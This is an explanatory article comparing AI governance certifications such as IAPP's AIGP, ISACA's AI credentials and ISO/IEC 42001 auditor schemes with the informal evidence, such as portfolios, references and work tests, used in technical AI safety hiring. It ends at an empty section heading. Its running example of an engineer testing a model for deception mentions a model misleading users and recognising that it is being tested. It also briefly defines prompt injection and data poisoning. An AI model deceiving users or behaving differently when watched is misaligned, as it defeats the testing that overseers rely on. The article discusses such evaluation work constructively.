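# Professional credentials for AI alignment and safety work compared with AI governance certification

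## What does a professional credential certify?

A professional credential is a formal statement by a third party that its holder has met a set requirement for some kind of work. Employers, regulators, courts and customers use credentials because they often have to rely on a person's work before they can judge it. People who work in artificial intelligence (AI) governance apply laws, standards and internal policies to how an organisation builds or uses AI, and they can sit established certification exams. Technical AI safety researchers and engineers work to find, measure and reduce dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Their field includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They have no comparable credential that employers or regulators generally accept.

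An in-house lawyer writing an insurance company's AI policy has to know which laws apply to the company's systems. For instance, she has to know whether the European Union's AI Act treats a tool that prices health insurance as high-risk, and which decisions data protection law allows a machine to make alone. She also has to know the company, including which teams have already bought AI tools without telling anyone. She mostly produces documents: an inventory of systems, a policy that names who may approve what, risk assessments, and records that an auditor could follow two years later. Much of this work can be checked against a text. If she puts the pricing tool in the wrong legal category, another lawyer can use the Act to show her the mistake.

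Suppose an AI developer asks an engineer to test a new model for deceptive behaviour before release. The engineer needs to know how developers train such models, how to write code that runs one through thousands of trials, and enough statistics to tell a real effect from noise. He builds situations in which the model would gain something by misleading its user, and compares what the model told the user with what it did. Then he has to rule out other explanations, such as the model being wrong rather than deceptive. He hands over test code, logs, and a report on how often the model deceived and under what conditions. If he finds no deception, the result is hard to interpret. The model may be honest, the test may have been too weak, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested, and he has no legislation to consult that would settle the question.

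AI alignment and safety work overlaps with AI governance in AI assurance, which means measuring and reporting whether an AI system or its management deserves trust. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says assurance workers will probably need to know machine learning, law, governance and standards. British assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find staff with all of these skills.

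### Types of credential

People use the names of credentials loosely, so it helps to fix them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of completion | A statement that someone finished a course, with or without a test at the end | A doctor's certificate from a continuing-education course |
| Certification | A voluntary credential that a body grants after assessing a person against a published standard; the holder usually has to renew it and can lose it | An American doctor's board certification in internal medicine |
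| Registration | Entry on a list that a professional body or the state keeps; it may or may not require proof of competence | A British doctor's entry on the General Medical Council's register |
| Licence | Legal permission without which a person or firm may not do certain work | An American accountant's state licence to sign audits |
| Accreditation | An outside check that a certifying body is itself competent and impartial | Approval of a nursing certification programme by the National Commission for Certifying Agencies |

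Certificates and certifications are the easiest credentials to confuse. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program* distinguishes them by what they test. A certificate programme teaches participants something and, if it tests them at all, tests whether they learned it. A certification programme assesses what people already know or can do, wherever they learned it, and usually has a broader scope. A certificate of attendance is weaker than either because its holder didn't have to demonstrate any knowledge or skill.

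Official documents do not always distinguish certification from certificate programmes. The UK government describes professional certification as a chance to develop knowledge and expertise, and registration as the assessment of existing skill. Under the Institute's definitions, a programme that teaches is a certificate programme. The American Nurses Association's *Credentialing Definitions* acknowledges that people use terms such as licensure, registration and certification inconsistently across settings and countries.

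Titles can also mislead. The American "certified public accountant" credential operates as a licence for some work, although its name suggests a voluntary certification. *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications* (Gehlhaus and Pancorbo, 2021) notes that every US state requires it of accountants who file audited or reviewed financial statements for a public company. A person can also be registered without being licensed. A retired British doctor, for example, may stay on the medical register after giving up the licence to practise. The value of a register, whether of doctors or of AI auditors, depends on what its keeper requires before adding a name.

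These credentials are much more common in some occupations than in others. In 2025, 75.1% of American healthcare practitioners and 62.2% of legal workers had a certification or a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. The figure was 22.4% for architecture and engineering occupations and 13.3% for computer and mathematical occupations. So the insurance company's lawyer comes from a field where most people hold a credential, and the engineer who tests models probably does not. Computing is also the only occupational group in the Bureau's figures where more people have a certification and no licence (6.9%) than have a licence (6.4%). Computing workers who hold credentials have therefore often chosen to get them without being legally required to. None of these figures covers people who work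 on AI separately.

### Persons, organisations and products

This section covers credentials for people. Companies and products can also hold certificates, and sales brochures can make it unclear which kind is meant.

The certification that comes up most in AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A certified company has satisfied an auditor that it has policies, roles and routines for managing its AI, and that it follows them. The certificate is not evidence that a particular model is safe or that a particular employee is competent. Individuals can also take courses and exams in auditing against the standard, so a person and a company can both advertise themselves as "42001 certified" and mean different things.

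The certifier's method also differs. An auditor certifies a management system by reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling records, whereas a body that certifies people gives them an examination. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the previous edition of the standard for bodies that certify people, named the examination as a characteristic that distinguishes them from certifiers of management systems.

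A product certificate would apply to a specific AI model or system. Bodies that certify products work under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and the UK government left the certification of AI products out of its roadmap. The closest comparison in the roadmap is the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of information technology. In a 2021 survey that the government cites, the average wait for that certification was six months to a year. A developer who waited that long might well have changed the model by the time the certificate arrived. The roadmap also discusses certifying processes, such as a method for auditing a system for bias, which is different from certifying the person who carries out the audit.

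Mix-ups of this sort also appear in hiring data. Gehlhaus and Pancorbo counted the certifications that American employers asked for in job advertisements between 2010 and 2020. For one large group of technical jobs, ABET accreditation was mentioned most often, 141,139 times. ABET accredits engineering degree programmes rather than people, so an employer who asks for it wants to know where the applicant studied. Gehlhaus and Pancorbo acknowledged that they could not separate certifications, certificates and licences in their source.

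A certificate for the developer or the new model would not show whether the engineer knew how to look for deception. The first would be evidence about the developer's routines, and the second would be evidence about the model itself.

### Who checks the certifier

A manager who trusts a certification on a CV is relying on several organisations. A certification body assessed the candidate, and an accreditation body may have assessed whether the certification body is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through an international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

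An organisation can certify people without any accreditation. In September 2025 the UK government reported that certifications in AI assurance already existed, that their quality was hard to judge, and that none were issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. Some of these certifications may still have had an outside check, because a certifier based elsewhere can hold accreditation from another country's body.

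The National Commission for Certifying Agencies, which accredits certification programmes, is one example of how such checking can begin. According to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Value of Accreditation Statement* (2025), it goes back to a body that the US Congress funded to develop standards for voluntary certifications in healthcare. Its standards later widened to cover all professional occupations.

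Accreditors have some power over the bodies that certify people, which is easiest to see when the rules change. ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for these bodies, came out in a new edition in March 2026, and Global Accreditation Cooperation gave them three years to move to it. IAS (2026), an American accreditor, will suspend the accreditation of any certifier it has not assessed against the new edition by 27 March 2029, and will cancel it if the certifier cannot resolve the problem within six months. ANAB, another American accreditor, required action sooner. Its *ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Transition Workshop* gives 1 October 2026 as the deadline for certification bodies to submit a self-attestation.

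An accreditor checks how the certifier builds and runs its exam but does not re-examine the candidates. The certifier itself must make sure the exam covers what the job requires, and ISO/IEC 17024 sets out how to do this.

### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

The new edition of ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026) defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". It defines the scope of a certification as the specific jobs, roles or functions that the certified person can perform competently. Certification in this sense is a claim that someone can do a job, not just that they have learned a syllabus. ISO (2025), the February 2025 draft of the new edition, sets out the detailed requirements, though the final wording may differ in places.

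Certification starts with a job analysis, a study of what people in the occupation do. The certifier must identify the tasks that make for successful performance and the competence each one needs, then confirm that the exam tests that competence. The analysis must also settle any entry requirements and how often people must renew. Subject experts and the groups with a stake in the result must all take part, and none of them may dominate. For the policy writer, a task might be to decide which legal category a system falls into, and it is fairly easy to turn that into an exam question. For the tester, a task might be to design a trial in which a model could gain by deceiving, and it is much less obvious what question would show that someone can do it.

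A job analysis also needs an occupation settled enough to describe. In AI assurance, the UK government found it unclear which combination of skills practitioners need, and it made a skills and competencies framework one of the prerequisites for any professional certification. The draft of ISO/IEC 17024 makes some allowance for immature fields. Under it, certifiers setting the renewal interval are to consider how mature the field is, how fast its technology is changing, and what harm an incompetent person could do. Its introduction also says that another form of qualification is sometimes more suitable than certification.

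The rules on training exist because an organisation that sells both a course and an exam has a reason to pass its own customers. The ISO draft allows the combination but classes it as a threat to impartiality, and the certifier has to show how it removes or reduces that threat. The certifier may not suggest that taking its own course makes certification easier or cheaper, or insist on that course if an equivalent exists elsewhere. Whoever makes the final decision on a candidate must have had no part in training or examining them.

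The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17024 loosens the rule on who may examine candidates. The 2012 edition barred people from examining anyone they had trained in the previous two years, although a certifier could shorten the period if it showed that impartiality did not suffer. The draft drops the fixed period and lets a trainer examine a former student if the certifier can demonstrate that it controls the conflict of interest. *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (Anastasopoulos, 2026), a summary for certifiers, describes the separation as "evidence-based, not rule-based". The change is smaller than that phrase suggests, because certifiers could already shorten the period, but it would matter in a small field. The people able to judge technical safety work are often the people who teach it, so a strict bar could leave a certifier with hardly any examiners.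 However, under the draft, outsiders have to trust the certifier's own account of how it handles the conflict, or the accreditor's reading of that account.

Certification must also expire. The draft requires certifiers to confirm at renewal that the person is still competent, and a form in which holders vouch for their own competence is not enough. Certifiers need procedures for suspending and withdrawing the credential, and they must tell anyone who asks whether a named person currently holds it and what it covers. Certificates of completion usually carry none of these requirements.

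### Knowledge, skill, experience and conduct

A credential can attest to up to four things about its holder: knowledge, skills, past experience, and conduct at work. ISO requires every certification scheme to specify the required competence, which includes knowledge and skill. Schemes must specify prerequisites, such as a period of work experience, and a code of conduct only "if applicable".

Even the compulsory part allows some choice, since the standard accepts written, oral, practical and observational examinations. A written paper is usually the cheapest to run for large numbers of people, but it shows knowledge much better than skill. Few credentials attest all four things, and those that come close tend to be expensive. A qualified doctor, for example, has sat written papers, examined patients in front of assessors and worked for years under supervision, and answers to a regulator that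 can stop them from practising.

Knowledge would be the simplest of the four to certify for the engineer who tests models. An examiner might assess his skill by giving him a model with a known tendency to deceive and seeing whether he detects it. Experience is harder to get, because an engineer can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives him access. Conduct would include reporting a result that his employer would rather not hear, and withholding details that could help someone misuse the model. A credential can offer only indirect evidence of conduct, such as the holder's signed promise to follow a code and the absence of any proven complaint so far.

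## What do AI governance certifications test?

AI governance certifications mainly test knowledge, usually with a multiple-choice exam. Some issuers also require experience, but they often accept an older credential in auditing or computer security as proof of it.

The AI Governance Professional (AIGP) is the obvious choice for the insurance company's lawyer, because it covers the laws and policies she works with. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit founded in 2000 that now also covers AI governance, issues the credential. *What Is AIGP*, a guide from the training company Training Camp, dates the first exam to April 2024 and lists no prerequisites. IAPP also aims the credential at people outside law, and its *AIGP Body of Knowledge* (2024) names data scientists, AI project managers and social scientists alongside legal and compliance staff.

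### The AIGP syllabus

Candidates prepare from a body of knowledge, the published list of what the exam may test. The current version, 2.1, took effect on 2 February 2026. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) outlines its four domains:

| Domain | What candidates study |
|---|---|
| I. Foundations | What AI is and why it needs governance; how an organisation sets expectations for its staff; policies for each stage of a system's life |
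| II. Laws, standards and frameworks | How data privacy law and other existing laws apply to AI; the main elements of AI-specific laws; industry standards and tools |
| III. Governing development | Design and building; the data used for training and testing; release, monitoring and maintenance |
| IV. Governing deployment and use | Whether to deploy a system; how to assess it; how to control its use |

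If the insurance company buys its pricing tool from a supplier, the lawyer needs Domain II to work out which rules apply and Domain IV to decide whether and how staff may use it. She needs Domain III if the company builds the tool itself. IAPP publishes a minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain, and every question must fall under a listed topic.

Domain III comes closest to the work of the engineer who tests models for deception, since it includes testing and monitoring, but it focuses on how to govern that work. A candidate might learn that a team should test a model before release, record the results and name someone who can stop the launch. She doesn't have to build a test or work out whether a model that gave a false answer was deceptive or just wrong.

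IAPP runs large surveys of qualified professionals, and its exam development boards turn the results into lists of topics called bodies of knowledge. This process partly serves as the job analysis that ISO/IEC 17024 requires. The first AIGP list had six parts, and IAPP expected to review it every six months. IAPP now updates its exams once a year, changing about 10% to 15% of the content and announcing changes at least 90 days ahead.

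The February 2026 update was modest. According to IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, IAPP expanded the section on AI-specific law to cover newly passed legislation other than the EU AI Act. It also added the word "system" where the text had referred only to models, and gave more examples. Annual updates suit legal material fairly well, because a new law's text and start date are usually published before anyone must comply. They suit material on model testing less well, because new testing methods, and new reasons to distrust old ones, appear without such notice.

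### The exam and its pass mark

The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, some based on case studies. Only 85 of the questions count towards the score. Certifiers commonly use unscored questions to try out new material before relying on it. Candidates get two and three-quarter hours plus a 15-minute break, and can take the exam at a test centre or at home under remote supervision.

IAPP reports scores on a scale from 100 to 500, with a pass mark of 300. To set the pass mark, IAPP first tries out the exam and analyses the results statistically. Its exam development board then reviews the questions and decides how many a candidate should have to answer correctly. IAPP reports that number as 300 and a perfect paper as 500. Its *Certification FAQs* warns against reading 300 as 60%.

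The candidate handbook, IAPP (2025), illustrates the conversion with made-up numbers. Suppose an exam has N scored questions, a candidate needs k correct answers to pass, and she gets c. The example then follows this formula, with 100 as the lowest possible score:

score = 300 + 200 × (c − k) / (N − k)

The exam has 75 scored questions and requires 50 correct answers to pass, so each question is worth 200 / 25 = 8 points. A candidate with 50 correct answers scores 300 and passes, while one with 49 scores 292 and fails. IAPP uses the scale to keep results reliable across several versions of the exam. If one version is slightly harder, candidates can pass it with fewer correct answers while the pass mark stays at 300.

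IAPP sets no minimum score for each domain, so a candidate can make up for a weak area with a strong one. A lawyer who knows the EU AI Act thoroughly could pass despite a poor result on governing development. An employer that wants someone to oversee a team that builds models could ask to see the breakdown by domain that IAPP gives candidates.

IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page lists the first attempt at $649 for IAPP members and $799 for non-members. A retake costs less and can be booked for as soon as seven days after a failed attempt. The non-member price includes the first two years of certification maintenance, after which non-members pay $250 for each two-year term. Members pay no maintenance fee, but membership costs $295 a year. Over the first two years, a non-member pays $799 and a member pays $1,239, although membership also brings access to events, research and discounts.

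To renew, holders submit evidence of 20 continuing education credits related to the body of knowledge. This requirement applies to each two-year term according to the order page, but to each year according to the study guide. IAPP automatically records credits for its own events, and holders report the rest. Credits are fairly weak evidence of the continuing competence that certifiers are meant to confirm under the draft of ISO/IEC 17024, since someone can attend 20 hours of webinars on new legislation and still misclassify the pricing tool.

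### What a right answer shows

The study guide includes three sample questions. One asks candidates to pick three things, from a list of five, that an organisation should track once a model is in use. The options are:

- data drift, meaning that the data the model receives changes over time;
- data quality;
- historical training data;
- internal training processes;
- response delay and computing measures.

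Historical data and past training do not change while the model is running, so the sensible choice is the other three options. Candidates get no credit for a partly correct answer. There are ten ways to choose three options from five, so a random guess has a one in ten chance of being right.

A candidate who answers correctly knows what to ask an engineering team to monitor. This is useful to the lawyer, who could write into the company's policy a requirement for monthly reports on drift in the pricing tool. A correct answer doesn't show that she could measure drift or judge how much of it should lead the company to withdraw the tool. Another sample question is about the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. Someone who has never written an assessment could still give the natural answer, which is to understand a system's possible benefits and harms.

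Case-study questions can get closer to the job because candidates have to apply what they know to a scenario, which, according to the handbook, may not be covered in IAPP's preparation materials. But IAPP still describes the situation and supplies the possible answers. At work, a lawyer first has to discover that the marketing department has bought an AI tool, then find out what it does from people who may not know. Comparing candidates' scores with the quality of the inventories and risk assessments they later produced would directly test the exam's validity.

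The AIGP covers conduct more lightly than knowledge. Every candidate signs a code that requires honesty and limits holders to work they can reasonably expect to do competently. IAPP can revoke a certification, and the holder can appeal. Candidates also promise not to help create a competing certification for three years after the exam, so one who wanted to help design a safety credential would have to consider whether it counted as a competitor.

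IAPP recognises experience through a separate title, Fellow of Information Privacy. Applicants need two IAPP certifications, one of which can be the AIGP, and three peer references. They also need three years in which at least half of their job was data privacy work, although a security certification can replace one of those years. The title therefore shows experience in privacy, and someone who has spent three years governing AI systems might not qualify.

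### Accreditation of the AIGP

ANAB, the American accreditor, has not accredited the AIGP, according to IAPP's September 2025 handbook. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four accredited credentials, all in privacy, and a September 2026 copy of IAPP's *Certification* lists the same four. IAPP has good reason to advertise any accreditation, so the omission is good evidence that the AIGP still lacks one. Employers can check with ANAB through its directory of bodies that certify people, *Personnel Certification under ISO/IEC 17024*.

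The mistake is easy to make, because IAPP's FAQ describes its certifications in general as recognised by ANAB. The handbook says that the unaccredited ones follow the same policies and procedures as the accredited ones. That may well be true, but for the AIGP an employer has only IAPP's assurance. An accreditor would look at how IAPP chose the topics, set the pass mark and kept its examiners independent of its training business.

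That last check matters because IAPP sells courses, textbooks and practice exams as well as the certification. In its study guide, IAPP recommends training as a step in preparing for the exam. It also tells candidates that they don't need to buy any particular product to pass, and that its instructors cannot see the exam questions. These safeguards are sensible, and an outside assessor could confirm them.

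### Credentials for auditors, risk managers and security staff

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and manage information technology, sells AI credentials to people who already have a related qualification. Its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is for auditors. For this credential, ISACA accepts qualifications that include its own Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) and the certified public accountant credential, according to @IT's *ISACA、AI監査資格「Advanced in AI Audit(AAIA)」の日本語提供を開始 学習キットも充実* (2026), a report on the exam's release in Japanese.

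ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certification followed in August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISACA Launches AI-Centric Security Management Certification*. Candidates must already be a Certified Information Security Manager (CISM) or a Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP). O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American occupational database, lists a three-year renewal period for the AAISM, with renewal through continuing education.

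ISACA's Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) has the most explicit experience requirement. According to ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*, candidates need experience in IT risk or advisory work and one of 25 listed certifications before they take the exam.

ISC2, the not-for-profit body behind the CISSP, is developing an AI security certification that was still unnamed in October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (2026), the exam will cover six domains, and candidates will need four years of paid full-time work in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity and one in at least two of the exam's domains. Certain ISC2 credentials satisfy the whole experience requirement.

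| Credential | Issuer | Prerequisites | Subject of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | IAPP | None | AI law, standards, development and deployment |
| AAIA | ISACA | CISA, certified public accountant or another accepted audit qualification | AI governance and risk, operations, and auditing tools and techniques |
| AAISM | ISACA | CISM or CISSP | AI governance and programme management, risk, and technologies and controls |
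| AAIR | ISACA | Experience in IT risk or advisory work, and one of 25 certifications | Understanding, assessing and managing AI risk |
| AI security certification, in development | ISC2 | Four years' experience, or an accepted ISC2 credential | Securing AI systems, including their data, design, operation and testing |

Employers can infer different things from the two certifications because their entry rules differ. An AIGP holder may be new to the field, whereas an AAIA holder has already earned an audit or accounting qualification, so ISACA's exam only has to test what AI adds to that work. But the earlier qualification covers general audit work. An accountant with 20 years' experience could pass the AAIA exam without ever having audited an AI system, just as the lawyer could pass the AIGP exam without having governed one.

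ISACA plans to launch an AI governance certification in early 2027 that would compete with IAPP's, and in October 2026 it was taking applications for the trial phase. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, told reporters that the certification would act as an "umbrella" over work in cybersecurity, audit and risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (2026). The insurance company's lawyer may soon have to choose between AI governance credentials from two well-established associations.

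ISC2's preparations show how much work a new certification takes before launch. Its exams already included AI material, but Casey Marks, its chief operating officer, explained in Network World's *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* that practitioners had reported new responsibilities and risks that those exams did not cover. ISC2 then surveyed 10,000 volunteers about the tasks in their jobs. It is looking for another 3,000 people to sit a trial exam in December 2026. The trial is meant to test whether the questions measure competence reliably and fairly, and ISC2 will launch the credential only if it goes well.

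### Credentials tied to ISO/IEC 42001

Several companies certify individuals in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, usually as lead implementers or lead auditors. A lead implementer helps a company set up its management system, and a lead auditor checks whether that system meets the standard.

Some of these credentials are accredited, unlike the AIGP. PECB (2026), a certification body, announced that UKAS, the British accreditor, had accredited its implementer and auditor schemes on 18 August 2026. Less than a year earlier, the UK government had found no AI assurance certification from a UKAS-accredited organisation. ANAB has accredited the versions offered by TRECCERT, a competing certification body, which sells them for €699 each, or €519 at an introductory price. PECB claims to be the first body UKAS accredited for such schemes, and TRECCERT claims to be the first accredited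 by any national body. Both claims can be true if TRECCERT was accredited before PECB.

Buyers still need to read the announcements carefully, because PECB describes its accreditation as covering people who implement and audit "AI systems", while both schemes concern management systems. A lead auditor in the insurance company would check whether staff had assessed the pricing tool's risks and followed up on complaints, but she wouldn't necessarily be able to tell whether the tool's prices were accurate or fair.

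Accredited certifications can also have very different exams, and some providers do not mention being accredited. Certiprof offers a lead auditor certification with 40 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes. Its announcement lists abilities such as planning an audit and cross-examining technical data. A short multiple-choice exam can test whether candidates know how an audit should proceed, but nobody watches them carry one out. Certiprof also tells candidates that they can "secure international accreditation" by passing, although accreditation is for certification providers such as Certiprof, not for candidates.

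### From lead auditor to certifier

Only an accredited certification body can issue an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to a company, so passing a lead auditor exam does not give a person that power. Aprio, an American accounting firm, became an accredited certification body on 24 April 2026, according to Inside Public Accounting's *Aprio Earns Accreditation for AI Governance Certification* (2026). ANAB accredited Aprio to certify organisations and TRECCERT to certify people.

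ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Under both standards, the certification body is responsible for the competence of everyone involved, including the people who review the auditors' findings and decide whether to grant the certificate. The body must work out what knowledge of AI and auditing each role needs, and show that the people it uses have it. It must also allow enough time for the audit and keep checking its auditors' performance, partly by observing them at work.

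An exam provider can't assess most of what makes an auditor suitable for a particular job, because much of it depends on the client. An audit team visiting a hospital that uses AI to read scans needs to understand different risks from a team visiting an insurance company. A lead auditor certificate may help an auditor show that she knows the standard and how to audit against it. The firm that sends her still has to decide whether she is suitable for the job, and its accreditor can question that decision.

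The lawyer might come across both kinds of credential in the same year. She could hire a certified lead implementer to help organise the company's AI policies, then pay a firm such as Aprio to audit the result.

### Safety and security in credential titles

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a credential called Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE). "AI safety" has several meanings, so readers can't tell from the title alone whether its holders do the same work as the engineer who tests models for deception. In a company that buys AI tools, the term can mean keeping those tools secure, lawful and dependable. Among alignment researchers, it usually refers to whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and how anyone would find out.

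An employer can check which meaning applies by comparing the syllabus with the tasks in the job. For the engineer, the employer would look for the design, coding and analysis of tests for deception. A course that explains these tasks would give useful background, but an examiner would need to see a person's work to certify that they can do them.

ISC2's planned certification is more technical than the AIGP. Its syllabus includes secure design, incident response, and "AI threats, testing and lifecycle management". Marks gave three examples of threats that security teams struggle with. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model's training data, and in model inversion, they use the model's outputs to recover information about that data.

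In all three cases, an outsider attacks the system. The engineer, however, is investigating a model that might mislead its users even without an attacker. The two jobs still overlap, since both involve looking for inputs that make a model misbehave, and poisoned data could make a model deceive its users. Someone with ISC2's credential might therefore learn the engineer's job faster than the lawyer would. The credential would be better evidence that its holder could protect a model from attack than that they could detect a deceptive one.

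### Evidence on uptake and pay

IAPP reports that more than 41,000 people hold at least one of its certifications, but that total includes its much older privacy credentials. Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial site that promotes the AIGP, says about 4,000 people hold it. The site presents this small number as an opportunity for its readers, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate until IAPP confirms it. Dimitriadis described uptake of ISACA's AI training as positive, particularly in Europe, the US and Asia, but the report of his remarks gives no numbers.

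A 2025 ISACA poll provides more evidence about demand. Of more than 3,000 respondents in fields such as audit, risk and security, 89% said they would need AI training within two years to advance in their careers or even keep their jobs, and 45% said they would need it within six months. However, ISACA sells to these people, and they were talking about training in general. People may not need a new credential to learn how to audit an AI system, and the poll doesn't show that employers prefer people who have one.

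IAPP advertises its certifications as a way to increase earning potential. Even if holders earn more than other people in the field, the certification may not be the reason. Someone who can spend $799 on an exam, or whose employer pays for it, may already have a better job than someone who can't. The problem is worse for ISACA's AI credentials, because every candidate must already hold another qualification that could raise their pay.

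A better comparison would be between candidates who just passed IAPP's exam and those who just failed. In the handbook's example, scores of 292 and 300 differ by a single question, so candidates with those scores should be about equally able on average. If those who just passed went on to earn more, the credential itself probably caused some of the difference. The study would have to account for people who failed and then passed a week later. It would also measure only the credential's effect on borderline candidates' pay, which could rise because employers trust the title even if holders do no better work.

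Gehlhaus and Pancorbo's counts of job advertisements cannot show whether employers want these credentials, because they stop in 2020, about four years before the first AIGP exam. More recent evidence comes from the US Department of Defense, which lists the qualifications it accepts for its cyber jobs under a policy called 8140. Training Camp reports that version 2.1 of that list includes neither the AIGP nor ISACA's AI certifications. An applicant for one of those jobs would need a different credential to meet the requirement, even if a manager valued the AIGP.

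## What do technical safety workers have instead?

Technical safety workers mostly show employers their past work. They also rely on references, employers' tests, and places in selective training programmes. These can all be good evidence of skill, but none is a certification, because nobody has assessed the worker against a published standard.

Suppose a programmer at a hospital wants to do the engineer's job of testing models for deception. She writes reliable Python and knows some statistics, but she has never published a paper and doesn't know anyone in AI safety. The insurance company's lawyer can look up the AIGP syllabus, pay the fee and book an exam, but the programmer first has to find out what employers in the field will accept.

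### The nearest certifications

Four general web searches in October 2026 found no certification for alignment research or for frontier evaluation (testing the most capable AI models). The searches did not cover research papers or news, so a small or recent scheme could exist. They found several credentials in related kinds of testing.

The most established credential comes from ISTQB, the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers. Version 2.0 of its AI testing syllabus covers language models, statistical testing, and red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. It also covers the "test oracle" problem, which is how to determine whether an output is correct. Safety engineers have a severe version of this problem, since they must also judge whether a false answer is deception or only a mistake. ISTQB recommends three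 days of training for the whole syllabus. A programmer would learn useful methods in that time, but probably not how to design a test in which a model could gain by deceiving someone.

Several smaller organisations certify red teamers or plan to. Learn Prompting, a training company, offers a professional exam called *AI Red Teaming*. It also sells an associate-level exam in attacking and securing language models, which it markets to "AI safety specialists" among others. BABL AI, an auditing company, ran a five-week, $3,000 bootcamp in testing and red teaming from March 2026. According to *BABL AI Announces New AI Test, Evaluation & Red Teaming Specialist Bootcamp* (Werner, 2026), participants would get a certificate of completion and priority access to a certification exam that the company expected to launch later that year.

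Failure First's *CARTO* announces what the project calls the first AI red team certification, although Learn Prompting sells exams covering much the same work. In a later post, *CARTO Beta*, Failure First was still developing the assessment and looking for its first ten testers, so an employer would learn very little from a credential at that stage.

A university-style course comes closer to the engineer's job than any of these exams, though it is not a certification. The *International Programme on AI Evaluations* ran as a pilot from February to May 2026, first online and then for a week in Valencia. Its ten modules included experimental method, red teaming, and evaluations of alignment and control. Participants did a small project in each module and worked in teams to design and carry out an original evaluation. The organisers planned to turn the pilot into a full master's degree, partly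 because they thought academic credentials could supply "the signal and reliability" that decision-makers need.

### Papers, code and degrees

A research paper lets employers judge a finished piece of work, often after peer review. A paper on deception tests would show that its authors had found a question, built an experiment and defended a conclusion. It would be weaker evidence about any one author, since a paper with six authors rarely makes clear who had the idea and who fixed the code. A public code repository helps because an employer can read the code, run it and see who wrote which parts.

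MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, uses this kind of evidence for its Residency, a longer programme for people who already have a research plan. Applicants submit one work sample, which can be a paper, a repository, a technical report or an evaluation. MATS tells them that it assesses their work, "not the titles or credentials on your CV". It doesn't require a PhD or a long publication list.

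Some good work never becomes public. An engineer at an AI company may have spent two years testing models that he can't discuss, and an independent researcher may hold back a result that could help someone build a more dangerous system. MATS partly solves this by letting referees vouch for confidential work, but this works only if the reader trusts the referee's judgement.

A research degree gives an employer two kinds of evidence: a thesis that examiners have read and a supervisor who has watched the student work for years. But the degree is slow to earn. JJ Hepburn, who advised newcomers at AI Safety Support, described the usual path in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, an older collection of forum interviews. Students take an undergraduate degree, then a master's in machine learning, then a PhD. Hepburn pointed out that small differences grow along the way. Someone who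 ranks 53rd for 50 places misses out, then applies for the next stage with a weaker CV than the person who ranked 50th.

A portfolio can take just as long to build. *How I learned to stop worrying and love skill trees*, a forum post that proposes a new credential, estimates that people entering alignment research need up to five years to build one and do good work. Employers and funders want to see good work before they pay for any. Aspiring researchers on forums call such evidence "legible", meaning that a stranger can judge it, and complain that they have to produce it in their evenings until someone funds or hires them.

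### References and work tests

A reference lets an employer rely on the judgement of someone who has seen the applicant work. Funders use references too. In the same interviews, Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for the AI Safety Camp programme, said it was hard to get funding without a personal recommendation. MATS makes references a little more comparable by asking referees to answer its own questions on a form instead of writing a general letter of praise, according to its *Summer 2026* page.

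The best evidence on how well these substitutes for credentials work comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which analyses five rounds of admissions to MATS's main fellowship. It is unsigned and may not be an official MATS publication, so its figures should be treated with some caution. Among the types of reference it examined, those from people at AI safety organisations best predicted which applicants mentors wanted. They were only modestly related to how mentors later rated the fellows, and other information in the application accounted for most of that relationship. References from inside the field therefore seem to help people get in more than they show how well those people will do. A manager outside the field, such as a programmer's boss at a hospital, could honestly say that she is careful and quick, but he couldn't compare her with other people who test models.

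Work tests give applicants without contacts a better chance because everyone gets the same task. For its winter 2027 intake, MATS set a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants who advanced in the empirical track, which covers experimental research on models, could then have to take a three- to five-hour coding assessment and a test of "research taste", or judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

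Over three cohorts, applicants' scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted admission fairly well. The chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one was between 70% and 78%, compared with 50% if the scores had no predictive value. But among the people admitted, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of their work.

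Coding ability may still matter. Weak coders had mostly failed to get in, so the comparison was largely between good coders and very good ones, and extra skill may add little beyond a certain level. The ratings are also rough. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single general impression explained 60–70% of the variation in the scores. The analysis recommends giving the coding test less weight or dropping it. I read the result more narrowly, as a reason not to rank strong applicants by their coding scores.

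### Courses and fellowships

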